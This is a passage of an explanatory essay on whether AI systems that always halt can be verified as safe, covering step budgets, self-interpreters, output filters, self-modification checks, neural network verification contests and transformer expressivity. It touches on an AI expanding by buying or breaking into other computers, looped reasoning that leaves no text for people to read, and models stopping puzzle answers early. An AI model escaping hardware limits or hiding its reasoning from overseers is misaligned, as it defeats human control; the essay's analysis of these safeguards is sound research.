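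The weak form is also enough to block the inference from all programs to superintelligence in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper, because a machine with a fixed budget doesn't meet their Assumption 2. If HaltHarm ran its unknown program T for at most *n* steps, a checker could run T for *n* steps itself to find out whether the dam would open, though this might take far too long to be useful.

However, a step budget does little to make a system safer. A program that opens the gates of a dam needs very few steps, so a system with BoundedRun and a connection to the gates would run it just as a universal machine would.

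CSER's words fit the strong form better, since BoundedRun does execute arbitrary subroutines, even though it cuts some of them short. Computability theory doesn't rule out the strong form. For any list of tasks that computers can do in a reasonable time, engineers could write a separate total program for each task and provide no way of entering new programs, as on a pocket calculator. But the list may include tracing unfamiliar code. A system that could reliably work out what any piece of code does in its first 200 steps would amount to BoundedRun with a budget of 200, even if nobody intended to build an interpreter.

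### Why a total language cannot interpret itself

Total languages have a limitation that universal ones don't. Suppose that every program in a language L stops, and that somebody has written an interpreter for L in L itself. This interpreter, U, takes the text of any L program and an input, and returns whatever that program would have returned. Then anyone could write another L program:

```
program Q(x):
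    return U(x, x) + 1
```

Q treats its input as the text of a program, runs that program on its own text and adds 1 to the result. Since Q is an L program, it must return some number when given its own text. By Q's definition, that number is U(Q, Q) + 1. But U(Q, Q) is the number Q returns on its own text, so the number would have to be one more than itself. Therefore U cannot exist. *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* (Ding and Zhang, 2024) gives this proof for all total computable functions and notes that it works for any smaller class that allows something like adding 1. In a universal language there is no contradiction, because Q never stops when given its own text.

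BoundedRun avoids the contradiction in a different way. Suppose Q calls BoundedRun with a budget of 1,000 steps instead of calling U, and treats "out of time" as 0. When Q runs on its own text, it cannot finish within 1,000 steps, because that would bring the contradiction back. So BoundedRun returns "out of time" and Q returns 1, without contradiction.

A LOOP program could use BoundedRun to interpret every LOOP program if it could calculate a big enough budget for each one. Meyer and Ritchie's time limits are big enough, but calculating them for loops nested to every depth requires computing Ackermann's function, which no LOOP program can do.

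For decades computer scientists took the proof to mean that no total language could have a self-interpreter. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) then presented one for F-omega, a small language in which every program stops. F-omega gives every expression a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and rejects combinations that don't match. The line in Q that runs a program on its own text fails this check, so the contradiction does not arise.

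Their result depends on what counts as an interpreter. As Ding and Zhang explain, Brown and Palsberg's program turns a coded F-omega program back into the original and relies on a separate checker to make sure the types match. Real interpreters usually receive plain text and check it themselves. Ding and Zhang proved that F-omega cannot contain both an interpreter of that sort for itself and a routine for joining two pieces of code. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, Andrej Bauer (2016) showed that practically any total language has a self-interpreter under Brown and Palsberg's 2016 definition. He admitted that his own example abused the definition and asked for a better one.

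Few useful tasks need what the proof forbids. A total system can still run Python programs, or programs in its own language, up to its compute limit. Turner notes that a total language can contain its own compiler, which translates programs without running them, and that its interpreter can always be written in a somewhat stronger total language. A total system cannot reproduce, for every input, the full run of any system as powerful as itself. That might matter if someone asked an AI to predict exactly what a copy of itself would do over a long run, but people can't make such predictions about themselves either.

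### Longer programs

Total languages can also make programs longer, sometimes enormously. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved a theorem about this, which the computer scientist Robert Harper explains in the blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). For any total language for functions on whole numbers and any rate of growth, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the language can express some function whose shortest program there is longer, by at least that factor, than its shortest program in a universal language.

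Harper's explanation is that a program in a total language must contain, in some form, a proof that it stops. In a universal language the programmer can keep that proof elsewhere or do without it, and the proof that a short program stops can be very long.

Harper illustrates this drawback with the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can be found by subtracting the smaller number from the larger until one of them is 0. For 12 and 18, the pairs are (12, 6), (6, 6) and (0, 6), so the answer is 6. Each subtraction reduces the sum of the two numbers, so a LOOP program could safely allow 12 + 18 = 30 rounds. It would need only three and waste the other 27. For a pair of twenty-digit numbers, the wasted rounds could take thousands of years. He accepts that better total languages can avoid much of this waste. One way is to let a loop end early, which still guarantees that the program stops.

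He thinks harder cases will turn up, though, because a language designer who fixes the acceptable kinds of proof in advance cannot foresee every program. His example is the Collatz problem, which takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this always ends, so nobody can write it as a total program in the obvious way. A step budget removes the need for a proof. Starting from 27, the sequence reaches 1 after 111 steps, and BoundedRun would report this given a modest budget.

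Budgets also remove most of the practical importance of Blum's theorem. Suppose P is a short program in a universal language. BoundedRun with P written into it and a budget of 10¹⁰⁰ is a total program, and it is longer than P only by the length of BoundedRun and a few digits. If P always finishes within the budget, this total program computes the same function. Blum's enormous differences in length can therefore arise only for functions whose short programs take more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps on some inputs. Nobody could wait for the answers on those inputs, and the version with a budget is correct on all the others. Programmers who want a real answer every time, and never "out of time", still have to prove how long their programs take.

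### Searches that nobody can time in advance

Many tasks people face have deadlines. A driver has to brake within a second or so, and a doctor usually has to settle on a diagnosis within days. A limit on running time, set at the deadline, changes nothing for a system that has to answer by then anyway.

Proof search is a much harder case. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If a statement follows from the axioms, the program will eventually find a proof, but if it doesn't, the program may search forever. No formula can set a search limit that is high enough for every provable statement. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by searching up to that limit, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this. So no program that always stops can find a proof whenever one exists.

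Mathematicians don't do that task either. They work on particular statements, have ideas about where to look, and eventually give up or die. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an opinion piece on an AI discussion forum, argues that theorems about fully general procedures have little bearing on what an AI could achieve, because a particular problem may have a regularity to exploit or be avoidable altogether. The piece discusses theorems about how fast programs can be, but its argument applies equally to theorems about whether they stop. One reader objected that intelligence must ultimately come down to trying possibilities one after another, as evolution does. A reply pointed out that people have designed engines and computer processors, which evolution never produced in billions of years of trial and error. That suggests choosing well where to search can matter more than unlimited time, though it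 doesn't show that we can always know beforehand how much time is enough.

When nobody knows how long a search will take, it can run under a renewable time limit. A search that stops after a day can report that no proof shorter than a certain length exists. That report is true and useful, and its reader can decide whether to run the search for another day. Turner took a similar approach to operating systems, which are supposed to run indefinitely. He treated an operating system as a program that turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses and is guaranteed to produce each response in finitely many steps. Harper describes such computing as continuing "for as long as one wishes, without bound".

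Who renews the budget then makes a large difference. Suppose a simple rule starts with 1,000 steps and doubles the budget whenever the answer is "out of time". Every run stops, but the rule and the interpreter together form a universal machine. For any program that needs more than 1,000 steps, this machine does less than four times the work of an uninterrupted run, even if it restarts the program each time. An engineer who limited the interpreter's budget but let the surrounding software renew that budget automatically would not have met even the weak form of the claim.

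If a person can refuse each renewal, there is still no way to determine in general whether HaltHarm would open the dam after some number of renewals. But before agreeing to a renewal, the person needs to know whether it would do so within the next thousand steps, which is decidable.

Open-ended research already runs on renewable budgets. A laboratory may look for a vaccine for decades, but its experiments end and its grants expire unless funders renew them. This work doesn't require a program that runs without limit. Research is a more serious problem for the strong form of the claim, because people who study epidemics write new simulations as their questions change, and often nobody could have listed those programs in advance. A system without any interpreter would have to get the same results from routines its makers had already chosen, or wait for them to add another.

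## Whether a system that always stops is easier to verify

An AI system loses almost nothing by having to stop within a generous number of steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that guaranteeing that the system stops would also make it possible to check its behaviour. They accept that no procedure can judge every AI, but they think engineers should start from a few operations that provably have the property they want, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and require the finished system to halt.

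They define good behaviour with a judge function, a program that takes an input and the system's output and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. They consider a system aligned if the judge returns TRUE for every input. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, they assume somebody has already written down what counts as acceptable.

Halting is easy to preserve when a system is built this way. Each layer of a simple neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with 0. That takes a fixed number of steps, so a network with any finite number of layers always stops. Harmlessness is harder to preserve. A program that looks up which chemicals explode when mixed and a program that orders chemicals may each be harmless until someone connects them. Melo and colleagues require the chosen operations to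 preserve the chosen property, but halting is the only property they follow through a network layer by layer.

### Checking every input

Suppose a network of this kind takes an input of L bits. A checker can run the network on each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs and pass each result to the judge. This check always finishes, so whether the network is aligned is decidable.

A network that reads a 4 × 4 grid of black and white squares takes an input of L = 16 bits, which gives 65,536 possible inputs. Checking them all at a million a second takes less than a tenth of a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of checks. Melo and colleagues suggest that engineers aim for something like 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2 to the power of a million, but even 2⁸⁰ checks would take a million processors 38 years at a billion checks a second each. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three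 colours, has L = 24,576, so the number of possible photographs has 7,399 digits.

There are also too many possible text inputs to check one by one. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs of eight tokens. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, a checker that sees only a model's outputs may have to try every input, because any one of them could produce the single bad answer. A faster method has to use the structure of the model or of its inputs. Melo and colleagues mention that many networks divide their inputs into regions and behave like a linear formula within each, so a checker can go through the regions instead of the inputs. But there can be far too many regions to check as well.

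The fixed input length matters as much as the guarantee of stopping. Here is a program that always stops, with some Turing machine T and its input I written into its text:

```
program SlowDam(n):
    run T on I for at most n steps
    if T has stopped: open the gates of the dam
```

For any particular n, anyone can find out whether the gates open by running T for n steps. But SlowDam is safe for every n only if T never stops on I, so a procedure that decided safety for all such programs would solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that ensuring that halting is decidable also ensures that alignment is decidable. Their claim holds if the system also refuses inputs above some fixed length, as their L-bit network does. Most real systems could easily meet this condition.

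### Filtering the output

Melo and colleagues also propose a method that needs much less computation and no checking in advance. The system runs the network and releases its output only if the judge approves it. Otherwise, it releases a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts everything released, whatever the network computed. The method works for any model that halts, but a model that runs forever never produces an output for the judge to assess.

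One example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its training doesn't prevent it from outputting 1.3, which isn't a probability. A final step that forces every output into the range from 0 to 1 fixes this for all pictures, but it doesn't make the network any better at recognising cats.

The filter needs an acceptable stock answer for every input, which Melo and colleagues require in their definition of a judge. A chatbot can always decline to reply, but a car sliding towards a pedestrian may have no safe command left. Their judge also evaluates each output separately, so an agent could place ten individually acceptable orders that together supply the ingredients of a bomb, unless the judge takes the earlier orders into account.

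The paper concedes that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge function at all, and that halting only makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, without making the system aligned. It notes that an engineer could use the same filter to guarantee bad outputs.

### A halting model in a loop

A language model does a fixed amount of work for each token. It keeps adding tokens until it produces a special end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so the software around it cuts the text off at a maximum length, which ensures that every answer ends.

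An agent adds another loop because its harness, the ordinary software around the model, calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and passes its requests to tools. If the harness keeps going until the model reports that the task is done, an agent trying to repair a program might edit and test it forever, even though each call to the model stops. Melo and colleagues show how this construction removes the guarantee of halting, and with it the guarantee that the judge will ever see a final result.

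A step counter in the harness guarantees that an agent stops. If the harness allows 50 calls of at most 1,000 tokens each, the agent stops after at most 50,000 tokens. Its behaviour is then decidable, provided there is also a limit on what it reads. But if each call can bring in 1,000 new tokens from web pages, the number of possible reading histories for a model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 235,000 digits.

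Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that includes a time penalty, which grows until it outweighs any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter in the harness, which works whatever goal the model pursues. The penalty works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, and that is the kind of thing a verifier was supposed to establish.

### The objection from self-modification

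In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to this proposal. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but he objects that the search may take impossibly long and that checking one system is not enough for an AI that rewrites itself.

On the first point, he argues that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. He compares this to chess, where the right move in each of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions is decidable, but no computer could work through them all. He adds that the hardness result concerns the worst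 case, so a particular property of a particular system may still be easy to check.

His second objection uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which says that no procedure can recognise all the statements that are true in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them. For any Turing machine M, one can describe a table that records a complete run of M, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. The first row shows the starting tape, each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and the last row shows M halted. A finite table fits this description exactly when M halts, so the statement "nothing fits this description" is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could recognise all such truths would therefore solve the halting problem.

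Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, and that a self-modifying AI needs such a certificate because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. He also proves that if a rule for self-modification turns some safe program into an unsafe one, then, under further technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule will preserve its safety status.

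Trakhtenbrot's theorem holds, but a builder may never face the problem it describes. A company needs a certificate for its own AI system on the hardware that system uses. Even if the system can modify itself, a fixed amount of memory makes the question decidable in principle, as it does for halting. An exhaustive search through every state the memory can hold, following every possible input at each step, would also cover every later version of the program. The undecidable problem arises only if later versions can move to larger and larger machines with no limit set in advance. An AI that could buy or break into other computers might expand this way, which is a reason to limit its access to hardware as well as its running time.

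Builders can also restrict how the AI changes itself. Suppose a small, fixed program outside the AI's reach installs a new version only after checking a proof that it is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one. If the first version is safe, all later versions are safe, however many there are. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme like this and correctly objects that the AI would have to pause for every check and would lose safe improvements whose proofs were too complex. But he also claims that certifying each version separately can never guarantee that all later versions are safe, which is false for this scheme. His theorem about self-modification doesn't apply here, because the scheme never replaces a safe version with an unsafe one.

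His broadest conclusion, that no AI can be both general and verifiably safe permanently, depends heavily on his definition of general AI. He defines it as Turing-complete and able to modify itself without restriction, and he classifies any system that has stopped changing as narrow. A fixed system that beat people at every task they routinely face would therefore count as narrow. His definition can't refute CSER's claim that superhuman AI need not be universal.

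He gives one argument for building Turing-completeness into the definition. General intelligence has to handle whole numbers, he writes, and a system becomes Turing-complete as soon as it accepts "discrete iterated multiplication". LOOP programs are a counterexample, and so is primitive recursive arithmetic, the formal system for reasoning about what they compute. Both allow repeated multiplication without being Turing-complete. It is true that no procedure can decide all statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers if the statements can include "for every number" and "there is a number". But this limits what people can prove about multiplication, and it doesn't make a multiplying machine Turing-complete.

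### What engineers can verify now

The best-known success in verifying conventional software is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly ten thousand lines whose developers proved that the code meets its specification. Halting doesn't explain the success, because an operating system is meant to keep running. The developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind, and much of the work was showing that certain facts are true at the start and that every operation keeps them true. The proof took experts years, and researchers have begun to use language models to write such proofs, as in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026).

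Neural networks are harder because training, not a programmer, sets their internal numbers (called parameters), and nobody can point to the reason for each one. Verification tools mostly work by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between 0 and 1. It computes A = x and B = x − 0.5, replaces negative values with 0, and outputs A − B. Someone wants a proof that the output never exceeds 0.8. Since A is at most 1 and B is at least 0, the output is at most 1, which isn't good enough. So the tool splits the range of x:

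| Range of x | Largest A | Smallest B | Output is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Three short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs. In a large network, though, the number of splits can grow exponentially.

The best tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen of them. For each question, a tool had to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a refined form of bounding and splitting. These are its results on four of the benchmarks:

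| Networks | Parameters | Question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Do two safety conditions hold in every state within set bounds? | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Does the advice follow a given rule over a range of situations? | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can changing each colour value by up to 1/255 change the label? | 123 of 200 |
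| VGGNet16, which labels photographs | 138 million | Can small changes to some or all of the pixels change the label? | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu result shows progress in verification. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to check and some checks never finished, whereas the 2026 contest allowed about two minutes for each. The winning tool also found counterexamples for 47 of the 186 questions, showing that the networks lacked the desired property in those cases.

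VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one photograph. The controller certificates cover every state within their bounds, but those networks have between two and six inputs.

The transformers matter most for current AI, because language models use the same basic design. They are hard to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operations than simpler networks. The benchmark's designers had cut the models down to two or three layers, and the winner still failed on 77 questions. That result somewhat understates the winner's ability, since the designers had removed the easiest questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. But the designers had also removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers as a result. The organisers penalised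 ACT for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

Even the winner gave one incorrect answer in the contest. The tools don't yet have to produce proofs that independent software can check, so users have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but stronger guarantees reduce accuracy. In one of the contest's benchmarks, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly.

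The contest covers only small parts of language systems. In one benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proofs cover only the small network. The winner settled all 1,080 questions and found counterexamples for 662, so most of the guarantees the designers wanted were false.

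Researchers have begun trying to verify whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test of whether tiny changes to the input could alter the next token chosen by the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. A larger safety margin eliminated the unsound certificates but reduced this to 40%. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism for handling quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size with a simple symbolic program. Its proofs cover that mechanism on 1,280 prompts, and the paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

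Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, but some openly released models have about a trillion parameters, roughly seven thousand times as many as VGGNet16. The properties to be verified differ even more than the model sizes. "The label stays the same" is a comparison between two outputs, but nobody has a formula for "this medical advice will not hurt the patient" that a tool could check.

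A language model computing a single token already meets the conditions that make verification possible in principle, because it always stops and its input has a maximum length. Its developers still can't prove that it will never give dangerous advice. The weak form of CSER's claim, in which the system runs programs under a step limit, therefore makes verification possible in principle but not necessarily practical. Removing the interpreter, as the strong form requires, would help in practice only if what remained were small or regular enough to analyse, and a large neural network is neither. The practical proofs so far concern small networks, narrow questions and code written to be verified.

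## What language models can execute, in theory and when measured

In theory, a language model can carry out any program by writing text and reading it back. Trained models can follow procedures this way too, though they make mistakes. Language models therefore may not be the kind of system CSER had in mind, even though they do a fixed amount of work for each token and their developers don't write an interpreter into them.

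### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The lists then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each list, weighting some positions more than others. A small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to choose the next token.

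Each layer can process all the positions at once, so a longer input adds more parallel work but no more sequential steps. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work whether the input is a ten-word question or a whole novel. An ordinary program, by contrast, can repeat a loop as many times as its input requires.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one such pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if the network stores each intermediate value in a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of 100,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to give every position its own number.

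A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). A gate can have any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. These circuits can count, add and multiply, because those tasks split into parts that can run at the same time.

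Some jobs don't seem to split this way. One example is tracking a ball that starts under the first of five cups while someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 3, stays there, moves to 4 and ends at 1. The order matters, because swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 4 takes the ball from 1 to 4, while the same two swaps in reverse order take it to 3. Tracking a coin that someone keeps turning over is easier, because only the number of turns matters and a TC⁰ circuit can count them.

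Most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can track the ball through swap lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Even if the belief is right, it implies little about short lists. A network can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine those in pairs, and so on. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, and twenty for a million. A model with enough layers could therefore handle any list that fits in its input, if training found this method. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their limits apply only to large enough inputs.

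Training doesn't necessarily find a solution that exists in theory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports a test in which transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. In most of the runs without intermediate text, accuracy was about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

A single pass can still execute very restricted programs. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that takes the description of a TC⁰ circuit as part of its input and evaluates the circuit. That transformer is an interpreter for shallow circuits, which always stop.

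### Written steps as working memory

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. A model asked about the cups can write down the ball's position after each swap: 3, 3, 4, 1. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so the model can easily work it out in one pass. Each token it writes adds a step of computation, and the model can look it up later.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds for chains of different lengths. For an input of *n* tokens, a chain whose length grows with the logarithm of *n* adds very little. A chain as long as the input is enough to track the cups or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states. If the length can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

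The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine without having a tape. At each step, the model writes a token recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. Suppose that the machine starts at square 0 and does the following:

| Step | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 1 | left |

To continue, the model must compute which symbol is now under the head. It adds up the moves to get the head's position, square 1. It then looks up the last step at which the head was there, step 2, when the machine wrote a 0. If the head had never visited the square, the model would look up the original input instead. Attention can do this in a fixed number of layers, so each step of the Turing machine takes one token.

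The 2024 paper on serial problems similarly proves that a chain of *T* tokens is enough to simulate any circuit with *T* gates, however deep, even if the network's numbers have a fixed precision. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives a construction closer to everyday programming, in which a separate group of attention heads handles each line of a program. All the groups simultaneously fetch from memory the values their lines would need, and the network then uses only the values for the line due to run.

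These proofs concern idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's, for example, uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified version of a standard component. Polynomial chains can also be very long. If an input of 1,000 tokens needs *n*³ steps, the chain has a billion tokens, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second would take nearly four months to write it. Merrill and Sabharwal expect polynomial chains to be impractical for large models.

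Blank filler tokens cannot replace written steps, because they let the network do more work in parallel but add no depth. One pass over a polynomial number of them stays within TC⁰. Running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token does add depth. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. For example, a looped transformer can merge the cup swaps in pairs, halving the number of rearrangements left each round, while a chain of thought handles one swap per token. Unlike a chain of thought, looping leaves no text for a person to read.

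### From long computations to universal ones

A transformer whose chain of thought has a length limit always stops, so it isn't universal. The interpreter with a step budget isn't universal for the same reason. Without the limit, a transformer can run a Turing machine for as long as necessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the model must then end the chain itself, by producing a special token, because no formula can give the right length in advance.

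Researchers have proved that transformers are universal under several idealisations. Early proofs by Jorge Pérez and colleagues assumed that the network could calculate with unlimited precision, whereas real models store each number in 32 bits or fewer. But Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention is enough, with precision that grows only logarithmically, so 30 bits can number a billion positions. The proof still requires an unlimited chain of thought and an unlimited window of text for the model to read.

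In 2023 Dale Schuurmans gave a language model an external memory, so it no longer needed an unlimited context window. Ordinary software stores the data and passes the relevant parts to the model. The model has to do little, because a universal Turing machine can have a very small table of rules, and applying those rules correctly is enough to make the whole system universal. The software supplies the unlimited storage and the loop that keeps calling the model.

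Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used no separate memory system. They used a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it looks at the first few symbols, deletes the first one and adds new symbols to the end according to a fixed rule. If the string is *abb* and the rule for *ab* is to add *ba*, the next string is *bbba*. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine, then found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro, an existing Google model, applied every rule correctly.

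This result is stronger than an ordinary test of a model. Any computation by the Lag system uses only those 2,027 rules, so checking each rule once is enough to show that every run will be correct, however long it is. The guarantee requires the model to always give the same output for the same input, so the model was set to choose its most probable token every time.

The string can grow without limit. The model reads from the front and adds new symbols to the back, and millions of symbols in between may lie outside its window. Normal chatbots don't work this way. The string also has to be stored somewhere, and the machine is no longer universal if that storage runs out.

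The same is true of any model as companies run it, because it can read only a limited window of text. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If such a model always picks its next token by a fixed rule, it is a machine with fixed memory, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself.

A laptop also has finite memory, but it is reasonable to call it universal because the same program would run on a machine with more memory. This argument is weaker for a language model on its own. A model trained with one context window size may not have learned to use the distant positions in a window a thousand times longer, so we can't assume it would follow a procedure correctly there. The argument is stronger for a model whose harness stores its notes on disk, because adding disk space doesn't require changing the model.

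### Interpreters inside the weights

In the Gemini experiment, a prompt made an existing model act as an interpreter. Other researchers have built interpreters into a transformer's parameters (weights).

*Loom* (2026) describes several of these designs. In an early one, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues calculated weights by hand for a transformer that runs SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That instruction is enough to write any program, given unlimited memory. Loom's own weights also stay the same for every program. It keeps the program and its data in a fixed-size block of numbers, so it can only run programs that fit.

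Christos Tzamos has built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run, into a transformer. The user supplies the program as input tokens, and the transformer writes a record of the run. The network is tiny by modern standards, with seven layers and 36 numbers per token, compared with twelve layers and 768 numbers per token in the smallest version of GPT-2.

An interpreter can also be built into a model that does other things. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer, released in 2026, is a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on his compiler to put one language model inside another. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) includes a proof that uses a looped transformer in which a fixed interpreter decodes and runs a stored program.

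Engineers designed all these interpreters, so they don't show that training would produce one. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) tests whether training can do so. The researchers generated random programs in MicroPy, a small programming language, and trained a standard transformer to predict step-by-step records of the programs' execution. They report that the trained model then ran human-written programs that were not in its training data, with every token correct. Some of the test programs used conditional statements more heavily than the training programs did.

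This is good evidence that a transformer can learn an interpreter from examples. However, the model's window was fixed, and MicroPy is much simpler than Python. The model was also trained only on program runs, whereas a general language model learns mostly from other text.

These results create a practical difficulty for the strong form of CSER's claim, which rules out any general interpreter. Even if a company removes the tool that runs a model's code, the weights may still contain an interpreter, whether an engineer put it there or training produced it.

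### The argument over the Tower of Hanoi

General language models are much less exact than these purpose-built machines. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers used four puzzles to test models that write long chains of thought. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

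The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had to write out all its moves, and software checked every move. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each level of difficulty, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models did well with few disks but began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero at higher numbers. They also wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached that point, although they had plenty of tokens left.

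Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. This test is the part of the study that matters most for whether models can execute programs. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The same thing happened with a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, which takes fewer moves and is probably less common in training data.

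Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He objected that the models had reached limits on the length of their output or had chosen to stop early. He cited one model that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Output limits can't explain most of the failures, however. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so the solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550. He acknowledges that the models failed well before reaching the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 10 disks the models typically made their first error within about 100 moves, long before the limit could have made them cut the list short. Still, a later version of their paper drops puzzles with more than 12 disks.

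Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens per answer, but says he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test. This is consistent with the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found, because writing a program is a different task from running it. The standard solution is only a few lines long, and the models had probably seen it many times in training.

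Lawsen's clearest correction was that some of the models' failures on another puzzle were on versions that are impossible to solve. In that puzzle, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

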